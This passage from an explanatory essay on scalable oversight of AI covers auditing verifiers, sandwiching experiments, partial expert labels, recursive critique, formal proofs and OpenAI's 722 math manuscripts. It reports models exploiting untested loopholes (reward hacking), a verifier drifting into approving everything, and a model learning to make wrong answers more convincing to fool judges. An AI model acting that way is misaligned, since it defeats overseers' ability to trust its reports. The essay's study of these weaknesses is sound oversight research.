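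Expert labels can show whether the checker still works, and an audit may not need many. If experts review 300 accepted answers chosen at random and find no mistakes, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. To be equally confident that fewer than 0.1% are wrong, the overseer would need about 3,000 reviews without a mistake. Wang finds a similar rule for calibration error, which becomes detectable only when the number of labels multiplied by the model's error rate reaches about 1, so auditing a more accurate model takes more labels. Like Balcan and colleagues' guarantee, an audit's result holds only for answers from the same source as the sample, so it does not extend to work that people can't check at all.

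### Hiding the answers from the developers too

Experimenters usually hide the reference answers from the model but not from themselves. Simonds and colleagues, for example, needed a checking program to find a judge prompt that worked. A more realistic test would also hide the answers from the people who train and choose the verifier.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a design for such tests, based on a proposal by Ajeya Cotra called sandwiching. The researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than specialists. Ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model, without help from the specialists or their writings, and decide for themselves when they have succeeded. The specialists judge the result only after that. If it is poor, the researchers improve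 the method and start again. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, so that people could trust it on tasks for which no specialists exist.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of the design, with existing answer keys in place of specialists and no further training of the model. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU or 100 about short stories of some 5,000 words, with only five minutes per question. They could ask a chatbot for help but knew that it was often wrong. With its help, they scored about 10 points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. These results come from only four participants per task. The researchers excluded a fifth participant in each group who had outscored the chatbot without help, because the design requires people who know less than the model.

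The experiment tested conversation with a chatbot, but the same rule would suit a trained verifier. A developer could train a verifier on mathematics, then apply it to medical questions, choosing every prompt, threshold and stopping point without looking at any medical labels. Doctors would score the verdicts only at the end. The result would measure both the verifier's accuracy and the developer's ability to recognise a good verifier without labels, and supervising work that people cannot check would require both.

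Such a test can't include the tasks that matter most, because someone has to be able to score it. Success in medicine, law and engineering would be good evidence that the checker also works in a fourth subject that specialists understand. It would be weaker evidence that the checker works on tasks too hard for any specialist, and no evidence that the model isn't misreporting only the faults that no one can confirm.

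### Experts who can only rule answers out

Partial knowledge can extend such tests to more tasks. A difficult diagnosis may involve too many specialities for any one doctor to confirm, but a cardiologist may still be able to rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from judgements like this.

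Their method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options and one specialist for each option. For every question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether that specialist's option is the answer. A "yes" gives an ordinary label. A "no" rules out one of the wrong options, each with the same probability. Among the questions that got a "no", the specialist never rules out a right answer by the model, and rules out a wrong one with probability 1 ÷ (K − 1). The accuracy of the model's answers is therefore

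accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of the model's answers that specialists ruled out

Yin and colleagues apply this method to all of a model's answers, but it works equally well on only those that a verifier has accepted. Suppose each question has four options, and a verifier has accepted 1,000 answers to questions where specialists ruled out one option. If 100 of those answers are the option the specialists ruled out, then about 3 × 10%, or 30%, of the accepted answers are wrong. Nobody has to identify a right answer to make this estimate.

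The price is precision. The estimate of 70% right has a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with 3 points for 1,000 full labels. Matching the precision of one full label takes

1 + (K − 2) ÷ accuracy

partial ones, which is about 4 in this example and about 12 if each question has ten options. The specialists must also be right. If they wrongly ruled out the correct option one time in ten, regardless of what the model had answered, a true accuracy of 70% would look like about 64%.

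Yin and colleagues report accurate estimates on financial and medical benchmarks. They also used the estimate instead of true accuracy to guide an automatic search for better AI agents. The agents improved, so partial labels can help with training as well as auditing.

However, the method requires a list of options that includes the right answer, with a specialist for each. A long proof or a research plan has no such list. Specialists could still flag a step in their own field as wrong, and an overseer should value that information, but could no longer use the formula to calculate an accuracy rate from it.

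### People judging critiques of critiques

For open-ended work, an overseer who can't judge an answer may still be able to judge an argument about it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging gets easier with each added level of critique. A first-level critic compares two answers to a question and gives a final answer with reasons. A second-level critic reads two such critiques as well as the answers, and so on. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has a similar second-level role, but people did the judging in this paper's main experiments.

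Wen and colleagues first had 32 graduates judge each other's work on five sets of exam questions. Accuracy rose with each level of judging. In school mathematics, for example, participants were right 66% of the time when they answered questions, 83% when they judged answers and 91% when they judged critiques. But higher levels also draw on more people's work. Second-level judgements were at most 4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among first-level critiques that took the same total effort, and on two of the five sets the difference was practically zero.

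They then used Qwen models to write the answers and critiques for questions that the models answered better than the participants did. The table shows how often people reached the right answer.

| Questions and model | Without AI | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72 billion parameters | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
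| English, 7 billion parameters | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72 billion parameters | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People did far better with the models' work than without it, but they could have achieved much of that gain by copying the model's answers. A fairer comparison is with the accuracy of the AI-written answers or critiques they were judging. People beat that accuracy in 10 of the 12 cases, by up to 8.6 points, so they were adding some judgement of their own. In three of the four settings, results were worse at the last level than at the one before it. Each decline was only one to three questions, but the results do not support the hope that judging gets easier with every level.

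Self-supervision would need models to do the judging too, and the results were much weaker when they did. Extra levels of critique by AI brought little or no improvement on most questions. When one of the two original answers was right and the other wrong, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion picked the right one only 42% to 56% of the time. When both were wrong, the Gemma model found the right answer 14% of the time at the first level and 3% at the third, while the Qwen model found it 1% to 2% of the time at every level. These were small models without special training in critique, so larger models or ones trained to critique may well do better.

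The experiments with people do not show whether human judges would catch such errors, because Wen and colleagues left out every question that the model always got wrong. Those cases are the most worrying for a human overseer, because if every answer contains the same mistake and no critique mentions it, the overseer has no evidence of it.

### What a formal proof check establishes

Lean can check a proof without anyone having to notice its flaws. A small program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so a persuasive but invalid proof fails. Training the model doesn't change the kernel. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of ways to train models with less human input, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) count this kind of check among the strongest available signals. They add that a check that runs out of time doesn't show that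 the theorem is false.

The kernel establishes only that the formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version mistakenly defined every whole number above 1 as prime, the claim would have a one-line proof, since any even number n above 2 equals 2 + (n − 2). Lean would correctly accept that proof, but the actual conjecture would still be open.

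A person therefore has to read the formal statement and its definitions. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, and it doesn't get harder as the proof gets longer. A mathematician who cannot follow a 1,000-page proof may still be able to read the page that states its conclusion. If a model does the reading instead, shared errors are again a risk, because a model that misunderstood the problem may translate it wrongly and then approve the translation.

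The match between the formal proof and the written one is a further question, as Hansen's team showed with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper.

Formal proofs used to take people so long to write that they were of little use for supervising a model, but that is changing quickly. The Navier–Stokes solution took OpenAI's model about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, largely on its own.

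Running a program gives comparable evidence about software, but it covers only the cases somebody thought to test. Beigi and colleagues' experiment with planted loopholes shows how a model can learn to exploit the untested cases. Keeping some tests hidden from the model helps, and Yang and colleagues describe a system that rewards a program only if it also passes private tests. They also point out that a model's use of tools does not by itself make its reward independent. Even if a model runs code at every step of its reasoning, another model's opinion may still decide the final score.

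For claims about the world, the outside evidence has to come from observation or experiment. Each new answer may need its own trial, as in Wei's example of a diet. An overseer could use the results to audit a verifier's past predictions, but they arrive too slowly to use as training rewards.

### What mathematicians found in the 722 manuscripts

In its October release, OpenAI used these checks on results that nobody had proved before. Infobae reports that OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than finished papers and acknowledged that results without a formal proof could contain errors. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said about 50% of the results were published without full verification. Lean proofs covered 42% of the main results, which would leave 58% without full verification, but the two figures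 may measure different things.

The sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims and hypotheses, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg says an internal audit at OpenAI found the error, while Infobae's other report says outside experts did.

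Three withdrawals out of 722 would be an error rate of 0.4%, but that figure means little while most of the manuscripts have had no thorough review. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about results without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been formally verified.

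Some of the papers are also hard to review. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age that a senior colleague tried to read one about a favourite problem of his, found it unintelligible, and would have thrown it away as a journal editor. A Lean proof is especially valuable for a paper like that because it can establish that the theorem is true even if nobody understands the written argument. Mathematicians would still have to judge the assumptions and whether the result matters.

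The release could also serve as a withheld-label test. A developer could record a verifier's verdict on every result that has no formal proof, then compare those verdicts with the Lean proofs and expert reviews as they arrive. Nobody knows the outcomes in advance, so neither the verifier nor the developer could adjust to them. If the verifier came from the same model as the manuscripts, the test would also include the model's own errors, which are the ones it would need to catch to supervise itself.

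For a fair comparison, experts would have to choose at random which results to review, because the first results that people formalise may be the easiest. The manuscripts are also already a selection, since OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A verifier tested only on these manuscripts would be tested on few of the model's ordinary failures, so its false acceptance rate on everything the model writes would remain unknown. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, for the sake of open science, and the failed attempts would be just as useful for testing a verifier.

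### Does evidence that scales lose its independence?

Yang and colleagues argue that rewards that are easier to produce in large quantities tend to provide less independent evidence. A model can judge millions of its own answers for little more than the price of computing power, but those judgements depend on the same parameters as the answers. Yang and colleagues describe a system called SPELL, whose verifier could drift until it labelled every answer as correct if it were trained only on the majority of its own verdicts. This would resemble the always-yes collapse at Cohere. SPELL's developers limited the drift by checking the verifier's updates against questions whose answers a program could test.

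Using a different model as the judge doesn't necessarily restore independence. In another experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, a model trained against a judge that had no reference answers learned to make wrong answers more convincing, and those answers could also fool judges from other model families.

The table applies their argument to the kinds of evidence available to an overseer.

| Evidence | Cost of one more check | Can it share the model's errors? | What it can miss |
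|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own verdicts or votes | Computing time | Yes | Any mistake the model makes consistently |
| A judge from another model family | Computing time | Often | Mistakes that both models make |
| Program tests | Computing time, once the tests exist | No, if people wrote the tests | Cases without a test |
| Lean proof | Formalising the proof | No, if people check the statement | A written argument that differs from the formal one |
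| Specialists ruling out options | A short question to a specialist | Rarely | Answers that are not on the list |
| People judging AI critiques | About 15 to 25 minutes of a person's time | Partly, since the model writes the critiques | Faults that no critique mentions |
| Expert review or experiment | Hours to years | Rarely | Work beyond the experts or the experiment |

Most checks are not both easy to repeat and independent of the model, but program tests and formal proofs are. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat ease of repetition, independence and validity as separate properties. A check can have the first two and still reward the wrong thing, for example if it uses a faulty definition of a prime number.

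The exceptions are possible because somebody has stated exactly, in advance, what counts as success. People put their effort into writing that specification instead of judging each answer. They can use one set of rules to score any number of games, and one formal statement to test any number of attempted proofs. But nobody knows how to write such a specification for a good diet, a wise policy or an honest account of what a million lines of code will do. On tasks like these, the trade-off is as severe as Yang and colleagues suggest.

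The shortage of human checking is also much more severe for rewards than for audits. Training needs a reward for every answer, and there may be millions of answers, while a random sample of a few hundred expert reviews can reveal a common fault. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend sparse outside checks, such as occasional expert reviews or formal tests, to find out when the internal reward and actual performance begin to diverge. A developer could use self-verification for the rewards and human time to audit it.

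Developers would have to keep those checks out of training. If they reward the model for passing an audit, or keep adjusting its training until it passes, the audit gradually becomes another training target, and a good result no longer shows that the verifier works elsewhere. When people can check none of the work, the overseer can only audit the verifier on the most similar work that people can check, and cannot measure how much the difference matters.
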